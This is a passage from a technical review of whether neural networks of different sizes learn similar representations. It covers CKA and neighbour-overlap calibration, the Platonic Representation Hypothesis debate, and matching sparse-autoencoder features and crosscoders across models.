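Deleting the direction, as with the low-variance directions discussed earlier, would show whether the large model uses it. For refusal, researchers would remove the direction mapped from the 2B model and check whether the 9B model stops refusing, then compare the result with removing random directions of equal variance. If the 9B model still refuses without the mapped direction, it has another way of producing refusals, even if the vector from the 2B model steers it well.

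## Do networks become more alike as they grow?

A map fitted between a 2B and a 9B model describes only that pair. Many researchers have claimed more broadly that networks become more alike as they get larger. If they are right, a finding in one large model will probably hold in other large models, and a small model becomes a better stand-in for larger ones as its size increases. The early evidence came from image classifiers of different widths, and most of the evidence now comes from comparisons between language models and vision models.

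### Early results on width

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the number of filters per layer between groups. Networks in the same group differed only in their random starting weights. The distance between two networks, measured as one minus their PWCCA score, was much smaller in groups of wide networks. The researchers had expected this based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network succeeds because it is more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. Large networks would then more often contain the same subnetwork.

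They compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer of every network, so that layer width would not affect the score directly. This sampling probably understates their result, because two random samples from wide layers can miss directions that the full layers share.

Networks that were closer together also had higher test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96 between distance and accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggested that the distance could predict accuracy without a validation set. But wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so width alone could produce this correlation.

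The link also fails in other settings. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on independent noisy samples of the same task. For two-layer linear networks, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. When signal and noise are equally strong, this correlation is 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0 with equal numbers, 0.5 with twice as many examples and 0.8 with five times as many. Nonlinear networks showed a similar dip, and more similar networks did not always make fewer errors on new data. Umar and Laio varied the data rather than the size of the network, so their results don't show whether similarity also dips as networks grow.

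Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width experiment with CKA, on networks with 4 to 4,096 channels per layer. CKA between networks of the same width approached 1 as width increased, and it levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones. Chance doesn't explain scores this high, because the experiment used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and the chance baseline would be near 1 only if the effective dimension were near 10,000.

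Shared inputs could explain part of the rise, since wide untrained layers also have nearly the same Gram matrix. Comparing untrained networks at each width would show how much. But networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network, which suggests that training matters too. If a narrow layer were just a random sample of a wide layer's neurons, it would be more similar to the wide layer than to another narrow one, because only one of the two layers compared would be a small sample. With an effective dimension of 20, the sampling formula that Chun and colleagues derived gives a debiased CKA of 0.77 between two layers of 64 neurons and 0.88 between one of them and a layer of 4,096. Narrow networks therefore seem to learn a solution of their own, which makes them worse models of wide networks than random sampling would predict.

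The trend also has an exception. Nguyen and colleagues found that in networks that were very wide for the amount of training data, many layers differed greatly depending on the starting weights, because each network placed a different group of images far from the rest.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

All of these networks learned the same task from the same images. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola made the much stronger claim that networks' representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow and train on more data, whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the objects we see are shadows of ideal forms. On this hypothesis, images and text are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either one recovers that world.

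Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions, so matching rows of the two activation matrices describe the same subject and an index can compare the matrices. Huh and colleagues computed mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest value. The overlap rose with the language model's performance on tasks such as predicting text, but it remained low in absolute terms. For example, it was 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, though the chance level is 0.01. According to *Back into Plato's Cave*, Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA.

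The claim is stronger than this evidence supports. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the idealized learners in the hypothesis agree on all distances between inputs, whereas neighbour overlap requires only that models agree on which inputs are nearest. Two models can have an overlap of 1 and still place distant inputs very differently.

The evidence also comes from comparing language models of increasing size with a vision model, not with each other. If larger language models agree better with DINOv2, they may be converging on something, but small ones are further from it. Increasing agreement with DINOv2 is therefore no reason to think that a small language model resembles a large one.

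### Why searching over layers inflates the score

Gröger and colleagues identified a second way that size alone can raise a similarity score, besides the effect of width on the chance baseline. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The best score tends to rise with the number of pairs searched, even if the models are unrelated.

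Suppose the chance score of every pair varies around the same mean μ, and the probability that it exceeds μ by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ describes the spread. The probability that at least one of M pairs does so is at most M times as large. This bound becomes small only when t exceeds about σ√(2 log M), so the expected maximum is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. The pairs need not be independent. Neighbouring layers usually resemble each other, which lowers the effective number of pairs, but the maximum still tends to rise with depth. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found a higher maximum CKA with 128 layers than with 2.

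With 1,024 inputs, this effect is small if all pairs have the same chance baseline. Debiased CKA has a spread of about 0.0014, and ordinary CKA varies by about as much unless a few inputs dominate, so searching a thousand pairs would add roughly 0.005. The search can add much more if the layers differ in effective dimension, because the highest-scoring pairs will tend to be those with the highest baselines. A deeper model is more likely to contain a layer of high effective dimension, which can raise the baseline from 0.07 to 0.20, as in the earlier example.

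The calibration therefore has to repeat the whole search over pairs of layers for each random re-pairing of the inputs. Gröger and colleagues apply the same re-pairing to all layers of one model and record the highest score. They set the threshold τ from these maxima and rescale the observed maximum T to (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if T is below τ.

Using one re-pairing for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Re-pairing each layer independently would count similar layers as separate attempts and set the threshold too high. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result. About 5% of unrelated pairs exceed their own threshold by chance, so the best of a thousand would almost always be above zero. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this inflation in their simulation.

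### What was left of the trend after calibration

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs. The ratio of layer width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8 across these pairs. The table gives the correlation between a pair's score and the language model's capability, as ranked by Huh and colleagues.

| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
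|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, neither CKA nor SVCCA increased systematically with model size. Neighbour overlap, whose chance level is the same for every layer, still did. CKA with an RBF kernel of small bandwidth, which compares the distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment after calibration. So the models placed the same inputs near each other, but not at similar distances. Comparisons between language models and video models showed the same difference between measures, although neighbour overlap rose with language-model size only for the two larger video models.

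Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge towards shared local neighbourhoods but not towards a shared global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same distances also have the same neighbours. They caution that their results show only whether there is evidence of convergence above chance, because similarity has no natural scale. The CKA trend also weakened by about half, leaving a moderate correlation of 0.45.

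### Calibration can reverse a trend

*From Plato to Aristotle* traces the loss of the CKA trend to how calibration treats the best layer. The threshold τ comes from shuffled data, where the layer pair with the highest chance baseline usually has the maximum score. In the real data, a different pair may have the maximum, and calibration then subtracts one pair's baseline from another pair's score.

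Suppose a small and a large language model each have two layers, and we compare them with one layer of a vision model.

| Model | Layer | CKA with the vision model | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | early | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Small | late | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Large | early | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Large | late | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The best score is 0.30 for the small model and 0.36 for the large one, both from the late layer. If the threshold equals the highest baseline, the calibrated scores are 0.20/0.90 ≈ 0.22 and 0.11/0.75 ≈ 0.15, so the large model looks less similar to the vision model. If we calibrate the late layers alone, the scores are 0.26 and 0.33, and the large model looks more similar again. The early layer of the large model reversed the result by raising the threshold, although its score was not the best.

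The threshold is still valid for a significance test, because it shows how high the maximum could be for unrelated models. It is less suitable for measuring how much more similar one pair of models is than another.

The study tested this explanation on four families of language models. The trend here is the rank correlation between score and model size within a family, averaged over the 17 vision models, so it isn't directly comparable with the correlations Gröger and colleagues report.

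| Family | Parameters | Trend of the best CKA | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the largest chance baseline, which the researchers could compute from each model's activations separately. In Pythia, the best CKA rose by 0.024 for each doubling of parameters and the threshold by only 0.006, so the upward trend remained. In the other three, the baseline grew at least as fast as the score. The researchers report that they had predicted a clear drop for Pythia too, which did not occur. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant.

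Two further results support the view that the method of calibration matters. Debiased CKA has a chance baseline of zero for every pair of layers, so calibration changed its trend by 0.06 or less in every family. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families.

However, a mismatch between layers can't be the whole explanation. In the example above, calibrating each pair before taking the maximum gives 0.26 and 0.33, which keeps the trend. When the researchers did this for LLaMA-1, the trend unexpectedly reversed to −0.88. The layers with the highest CKA in the larger LLaMA-1 models may have high baselines. Whether CKA with vision models rises with size in that family therefore depends on which layers one compares.

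Preprocessing can reverse a trend even without a search over layers. With the capping and normalization that Huh and colleagues used, the middle layers of BLOOMZ showed a trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With length normalization but no capping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Outlier neurons are a plausible cause, since they can affect both indices. Neighbour overlap is thus robust to calibration but not to preprocessing, and the trend that Gröger and colleagues retained may depend on a preprocessing choice that all these studies carried over from the original one.

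### Ten neighbours among a thousand or among millions

The stability of neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, a neighbour counts as shared if it is among the nearest 1% of the set for both models. In a set this small, the nearest image to a photograph of a car may be an unrelated vehicle because there is nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* kept the same 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours among a million pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from a collection of web images. Among a million pairs, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 for OpenLLaMA 3B.

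As the number of inputs grew and the nearest neighbours got closer, the two models had fewer neighbours in common. With k = 10, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million, and with k = 1, from 0.058 to 0.001. The models can retrieve different but reasonable neighbours. An image model might retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model might retrieve a caption that names the same make of car. When k was one hundredth of the number of inputs, the overlap stayed about the same however many inputs there were.

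Among a million inputs, stronger language models likewise no longer agreed better with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did at k = 10,000. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories and that the original experiment could not detect anything finer. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but they argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

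*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the fall to a change of scale. If k stays fixed while the set grows, each input's k nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so a smaller disagreement between the two models is enough to push a neighbour out of the k nearest and reduce the overlap. The study measured overlap at k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs.

| Pair of models | Typical change in overlap when the number of inputs doubles |
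|---|---|
| Two Pythia models with 410 million parameters, different seeds | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision and a language model | −33% |
| Unrelated models | −50% |

Overlaps at k = 10 and k = 100 agreed to within 4% whenever k/n, the share of the set counted as neighbours, was the same. The two sides' measurements are therefore compatible, but Gröger and colleagues called a neighbourhood of 1% local, while *Back into Plato's Cave* calls it coarse. Researchers need to keep k/n the same when they compare overlaps from sets of different sizes. To claim fine-grained agreement, they need to show that the overlap stays high as k/n shrinks.

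The two Pythia models show that the decline is not inevitable. Pairs of models of the same type in *Back into Plato's Cave* also kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 among millions of inputs. The larger fall for pairs of vision and language models reflects a real difference between them.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* disputes the conclusion that convergence is only local. Neighbour overlap compares which inputs are related, while CKA compares how strongly they are related. Their results might therefore differ for this reason, and not because one measures local structure and the other global structure.

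To separate the two, the study compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all n inputs using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two models have in common, regardless of length. The researchers calibrated it by repeating the search over layers, as Gröger and colleagues did. In the same kind of comparison, with 204 pairs of models, the score generally rose with model size. It also ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as neighbour overlap did (rank correlation 0.968).

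That close agreement may be less informative than it looks. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In its comparison of a vision model and a language model, these links made up about 88% of all the links that the two models' trees shared. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters of neighbours, agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the study could not establish that their agreement grew with model size.

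*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also tested how far the models agree on distances. It gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge:

exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)|/τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances, and τ is now a tolerance rather than a calibration threshold. The table compares the weight of a single link with the average share of the original overlap that remained.

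| Tolerance τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6% | 5.5% |

Stricter tolerances also flattened the trend with model size, for both neighbours and trees. The researchers conclude that models converge much more on relations than on distances. But the first two rows are about what we would see if shared neighbours typically differed in distance by 10% to 15%, which is good agreement for many purposes, so whether distances agree depends on the chosen tolerance.

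### Do stronger language models keep approaching vision models?

Another disagreement is over whether the trend continues in newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* extended the original comparison to 55 language models and measured their capability on tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic. The researchers fitted a line relating capability to overlap with DINOv2 in the older models, then used it to predict the overlap of newer ones. The predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average, with an R² between −1.75 and −0.58, because the overlap had stopped rising. Leaving out models with further training after pretraining didn't change this. On two benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used, which test text prediction and common sense, the line still had some predictive value, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49.

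In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are good enough. They compared 21 language models with a newer vision model, DINOv3, on image sets with different kinds of captions. The table gives the correlation between overlap and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation | p-value |
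|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Short, written by a model | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| The same, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |

Calibration left the correlation for detailed captions unchanged. A shortened version of the captions did nearly as well as the original, so clear description of the image seems to matter, rather than length. On the detailed captions, overlap also correlated with accuracy on science questions (0.73) but not significantly with accuracy on arithmetic problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that world knowledge helps a language model agree with a vision model but mathematical skill doesn't.

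The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One tests whether a line fitted to older models predicts newer ones, and the other tests whether overlap and capability are correlated across a mixed group. Both found a weak relationship on the Wikipedia captions. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 inputs and k = 10, so their trend concerns only coarse agreement, and we can't infer that it would hold among a million inputs.

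They also found that the agreement was concentrated in the later layers, peaking at 0.143 between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The last layer never gave the best score, so researchers who compare only final layers would underestimate the similarity. Reducing each layer to its main principal components preserved the overlap, or slightly raised it, as long as the components held 40% of the variance. About 100 dimensions were enough, although the language models' layers had 1,536 to 5,120. The similarity that these studies report may therefore involve a small part of each model, and it doesn't show what the remaining dimensions do.

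### Which disagreements remain

Differences in k, in the choice of layers and in preprocessing account for much of the dispute, but part of it seems to come from vision and language models disagreeing about fine distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested whether short captions caused this disagreement by using captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of its level between two vision models, while RSA reached only 51% to 58%.

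This gap between the two indices arises because CKA gives most of its weight to a few strong directions. When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of each model, which supplied 80% of the weight in CKA, RSA between the models was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker directions. The weaker directions hold distinctions that each model makes consistently but the other doesn't share. They aren't noise, because each model's agreement with its own full representation kept rising as the researchers added them.

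Two models could share a common structure, with the same neighbours, and still have low CKA if they ranked all distances in the same order but stretched them differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested this on 136 pairs of vision and language models by fitting an order-preserving curve from one model's distances to the other's. The curve explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did, typically about 0.1% of the mismatch or less. The models differ in which inputs they place closer together, not only in the scale of the distances.

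It is still an open question whether global similarity grows with network size. The trend in calibrated CKA depends on the model family, the layer and the preprocessing. There is no agreed reason to prefer one of these protocols, except that it helps to use an index whose chance baseline doesn't change with the layer.

The studies' reference figures are the most relevant to comparing language models of different sizes. For pairs of models of the same type, including OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B, neighbour overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 among millions of inputs, so such models share roughly four to six of each input's ten nearest neighbours. The distances between captions of images in the same class also had almost the same ranking in six language models from several families, with an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98. These scores are much higher than any between a vision and a language model. The results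 show that language models resemble one another on such inputs, but they come from a few pairs and don't show whether the resemblance increases with size.

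## Do matching sparse-autoencoder features show that two networks share structure?

A similarity score for a whole layer doesn't show whether two networks both represent a particular concept, such as a request for illegal help. To find out, researchers split each layer's activations into separate concepts and look for the same ones in both networks. Single neurons are poor units for this comparison because many of them respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference as long as few concepts are active on any one token. If that is right, a method that writes each token's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list should recover the concepts.

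### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. The encoder turns a token's activation vector x into coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b), where training sets M and b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Σ cᵢfᵢ. The vectors fᵢ are the features, and together they form the dictionary. Training minimizes

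‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of each coefficient, so most coefficients end up at zero. Each feature vector has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller.

The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain. Suppose x consists of a single feature with strength a. The best coefficient minimizes (a − c)² + αc, which gives c = a − α/2, or zero if a is below α/2, so weak features are lost. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients for each token (TopK) or the largest ones across a batch of tokens (BatchTopK).

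The researcher chooses the dictionary size, usually as a multiple of the layer's width, and controls the sparsity through α or k. The network under study doesn't determine either choice. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. But 2%, 35% and 65% of the features, respectively, were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million working features.

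### Matching features across widths

Within one layer, we can compare two features by the cosine between their vectors. That is impossible between a layer of 2,304 neurons and one of 3,584. But every feature also has an activation on every token, and we can correlate these if both models split text into the same tokens. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, built their comparison on this:

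1. Run the same text through both models and their autoencoders, and correlate each feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other.
2. Pair each feature with the one it correlates with most.
3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no token in common among their five strongest, and pairs in which several features share one partner.
4. Put the remaining feature vectors into two tables with one row per pair, and compare the tables with SVCCA and RSA.

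The rows of these tables are features instead of inputs, so the last step tests whether the paired features are arranged the same way in both models. Lan and colleagues estimated the chance level by pairing features at random. Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of the 9B model, SVCCA was 0.70 for the matched pairs and 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195 and 0.0004.

They also compared groups of features about one topic. The table gives each group's SVCCA score between a layer of Pythia 70M and a layer of Pythia 160M. The last column gives the calculated average absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers, which is about √(2/(πn)).

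| Topic | Feature pairs (n) | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, random pairs | One unrelated direction per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The last two columns agree almost exactly. Untrimmed CCA would score 1 for any pairing because there are fewer rows than neurons, so the low random scores suggest that trimming left a single direction per model. If so, an SVCCA of 0.70 shows that the matched features line up along one leading direction. That is well beyond chance but far short of a shared arrangement. The much lower RSA score, which involves no trimming, is consistent with this.

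The result also covers only part of each dictionary. Filtering typically kept about 20% of the pairs, and Lan and colleagues report that it raised the scores. They claim only that the dictionaries contain similar subspaces, not that whole dictionaries match.

Rare features are hard to match by correlation. The Gemma comparison used 22,500 tokens for 16,384 features. If a feature fires on only one of those tokens, any feature in the other dictionary that also fires only there has a correlation of 1 with it, even if the two respond to different things in other text. A repeat on the Pythia models with 90,000 tokens gave similar scores, so these chance matches probably don't explain the overall result. They could still mislead someone who looks up the match for a single feature.

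### Features in untrained networks

Two networks could have matching features just because both process the same text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much a sparse autoencoder can extract from an untrained network. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and a language model used each description to judge where the feature fires. The automated interpretability score is the accuracy of those judgments.

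For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The score did fall to near chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a fresh random vector for each token, so that no word had a consistent representation. Random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The score is therefore least able to detect learning in large models, where researchers most need it.

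Heap and colleagues suggest that language is sparse, since any one word appears rarely, and that a random network preserves or even strengthens this structure. One measurement, the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. This entropy is low when a feature fires on one or two tokens and high when it fires on many. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way, which is consistent with their features only detecting particular words.

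A feature for the word "the" in an untrained small network would fire in the same places as one in an untrained large network, so matching by activations would pair them with a correlation close to 1. The third step of Lan and colleagues' procedure even favours such pairs, since it keeps only pairs whose features share one of the tokens that activate them most strongly.

Comparing the feature vectors is a better safeguard. The two untrained networks would place their word features in unrelated directions, so their arrangements should not match. Lan and colleagues checked a related case by comparing Pythia 70M with a copy whose weights they had randomized, except for the token embeddings. SVCCA and RSA scores were both very low, and only about 1% of the pairs survived the filters. When they trained autoencoders just as briefly on ordinary models, 2% to 4% survived. This is good evidence that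 the method doesn't report similarity everywhere. The check didn't cover two untrained networks of different widths, which is the comparison most relevant to size.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary can also score well without learning much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a sum of about 20 of them, with some directions occurring far more often than others. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 features and the correct sparsity. Four designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

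For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, the baselines were autoencoders with some parts kept at or near random values. In one version, the feature vectors stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder vectors stayed random, which fixes the pattern of tokens each feature responds to. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders in an experiment centred on Gemma 2 2B.

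| Test | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Good scores on these tests for both dictionaries are therefore no evidence that either network uses the matched features as units. The artificial test also suggests a possible bias: if autoencoders mostly recover frequent directions, the matched pairs will mostly concern common concepts, and both dictionaries may miss the rarer ones that matter for safety.

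### Two dictionaries for one network

Training two sparse autoencoders on the same network shows how much mismatch comes from the method, since the network is the same for both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

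Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but its closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the network uses.

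A cross-model match rate needs a same-model match rate for comparison. In Lan and colleagues' appendix, two autoencoders trained on Pythia 70M, differing only in the seed, had an average SVCCA of 0.376 on corresponding layers, well below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. They attribute the low score to short training, and autoencoders for a one-layer toy model reached 0.94. The quality of the autoencoders can apparently matter more than whether they come from the same network.

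The amount of instability depends on the autoencoder's design. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table shows some of the designs they compared, each with 16,384 features.

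| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained (%) | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| TopK at several sparsities at once | 64 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |

The designs that reconstruct best are not the most stable. Both teams found that TopK dictionaries become less reproducible when more features can be active, so changing the sparsity setting alone can change the match rate.

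Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features, those that fail to recur, matter less. They deleted either stable features or four times as many unstable ones from the reconstruction, using more unstable features because these fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features). Deleting the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capitals and punctuation.

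The unstable features from different runs spanned approximately the same subspace, even though the individual vectors differed, so they were not pure noise. This can happen when several concepts lie in a space with few dimensions. In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 of 100 true features into a plane within a 32-dimensional space. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, whereas the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of vectors describe a plane equally well, and which set the autoencoder learns depends on the random seed.

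In GPT-2, however, the unstable features span a space whose effective rank, a measure close to effective dimension, is about 60% of the layer's width. A random subspace of that size would on average contain 60% of any vector's squared length, so part of the agreement between runs would occur by chance. Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognize unstable features from their vectors. It did about as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on.

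Starting autoencoders from the same random seed can make their dictionaries look more reproducible than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public collection for Gemma 2 started from the same seed. If training leaves each vector at a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point and moves two copies in unrelated directions, the copies still have a cosine of 0.64 with each other, close to the usual threshold for a match. This can distort comparisons between layers of equal width, such as the same layer before and after fine-tuning. Layers of different widths can't have the same starting vectors.

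### Dictionaries of different sizes

Comparing a small model with a large one nearly always requires choosing whether to give both dictionaries the same number of features or the same number per neuron. Lan and colleagues used 16,384 features for both Gemma 2 models, which is 7.1 per neuron for the 2B model and 4.6 for the 9B model. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 per neuron, or 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. With dictionaries of those two sizes, one-to-one matching leaves at least 44% of the larger dictionary's features without a partner. Even if every feature in the smaller dictionary has a perfect match, the share of matched features is 100% for the smaller dictionary and 56% for the larger.

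The features themselves also change with dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose note that several narrower features in a large dictionary may replace one feature in a small dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose that the small dictionary has one feature for animals and the large one has m features for different kinds of animal, each active on an equal share of the same tokens. If all of them are simply on or off, and animals are rare in the text, the correlation between the animal feature and any one of the narrower features is about

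1/√m

This is 0.71 for two kinds of animal, 0.50 for four and 0.32 for ten. If the narrower vectors are at right angles to each other and the animal vector points along their average, the cosine is also 1/√m, which is below the 0.7 threshold for three or more kinds. A matching procedure would then find no counterpart for the small dictionary's animal feature, even though the underlying activations may be identical.

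A feature does not always split cleanly into narrower ones. A dictionary may contain a general feature for words that begin with L and a specific one for "lion", and the general one then fails to fire on "lion". If the general feature were matched between two models, its activations would differ on exactly the words that have their own feature, such as "lion". Merging is the opposite of splitting, and it happens because a small dictionary has to cover several concepts with one feature.

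Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds fell as they enlarged the dictionary on a single Pythia layer. This helps explain their lower figure for Llama 3 8B, whose dictionary was four times as large, so the drop from 42% to 30% isn't clear evidence about model size. Lan and colleagues saw no consistent trend when they varied dictionary sizes on the Pythia models, but they kept only 3% to 4% of the pairs in the within-model tests and did not measure feature splitting.

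### One dictionary for both networks

A crosscoder uses one dictionary for both networks. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works and where it fails. A single encoder takes both networks' activations on a token and produces one list of coefficients. Each feature has two decoder vectors, d_A for network A and d_B for network B, and the crosscoder reconstructs each network's activations from the shared coefficients and that network's decoder vectors. The networks can have different widths, although Minder and colleagues studied two models of the same size.

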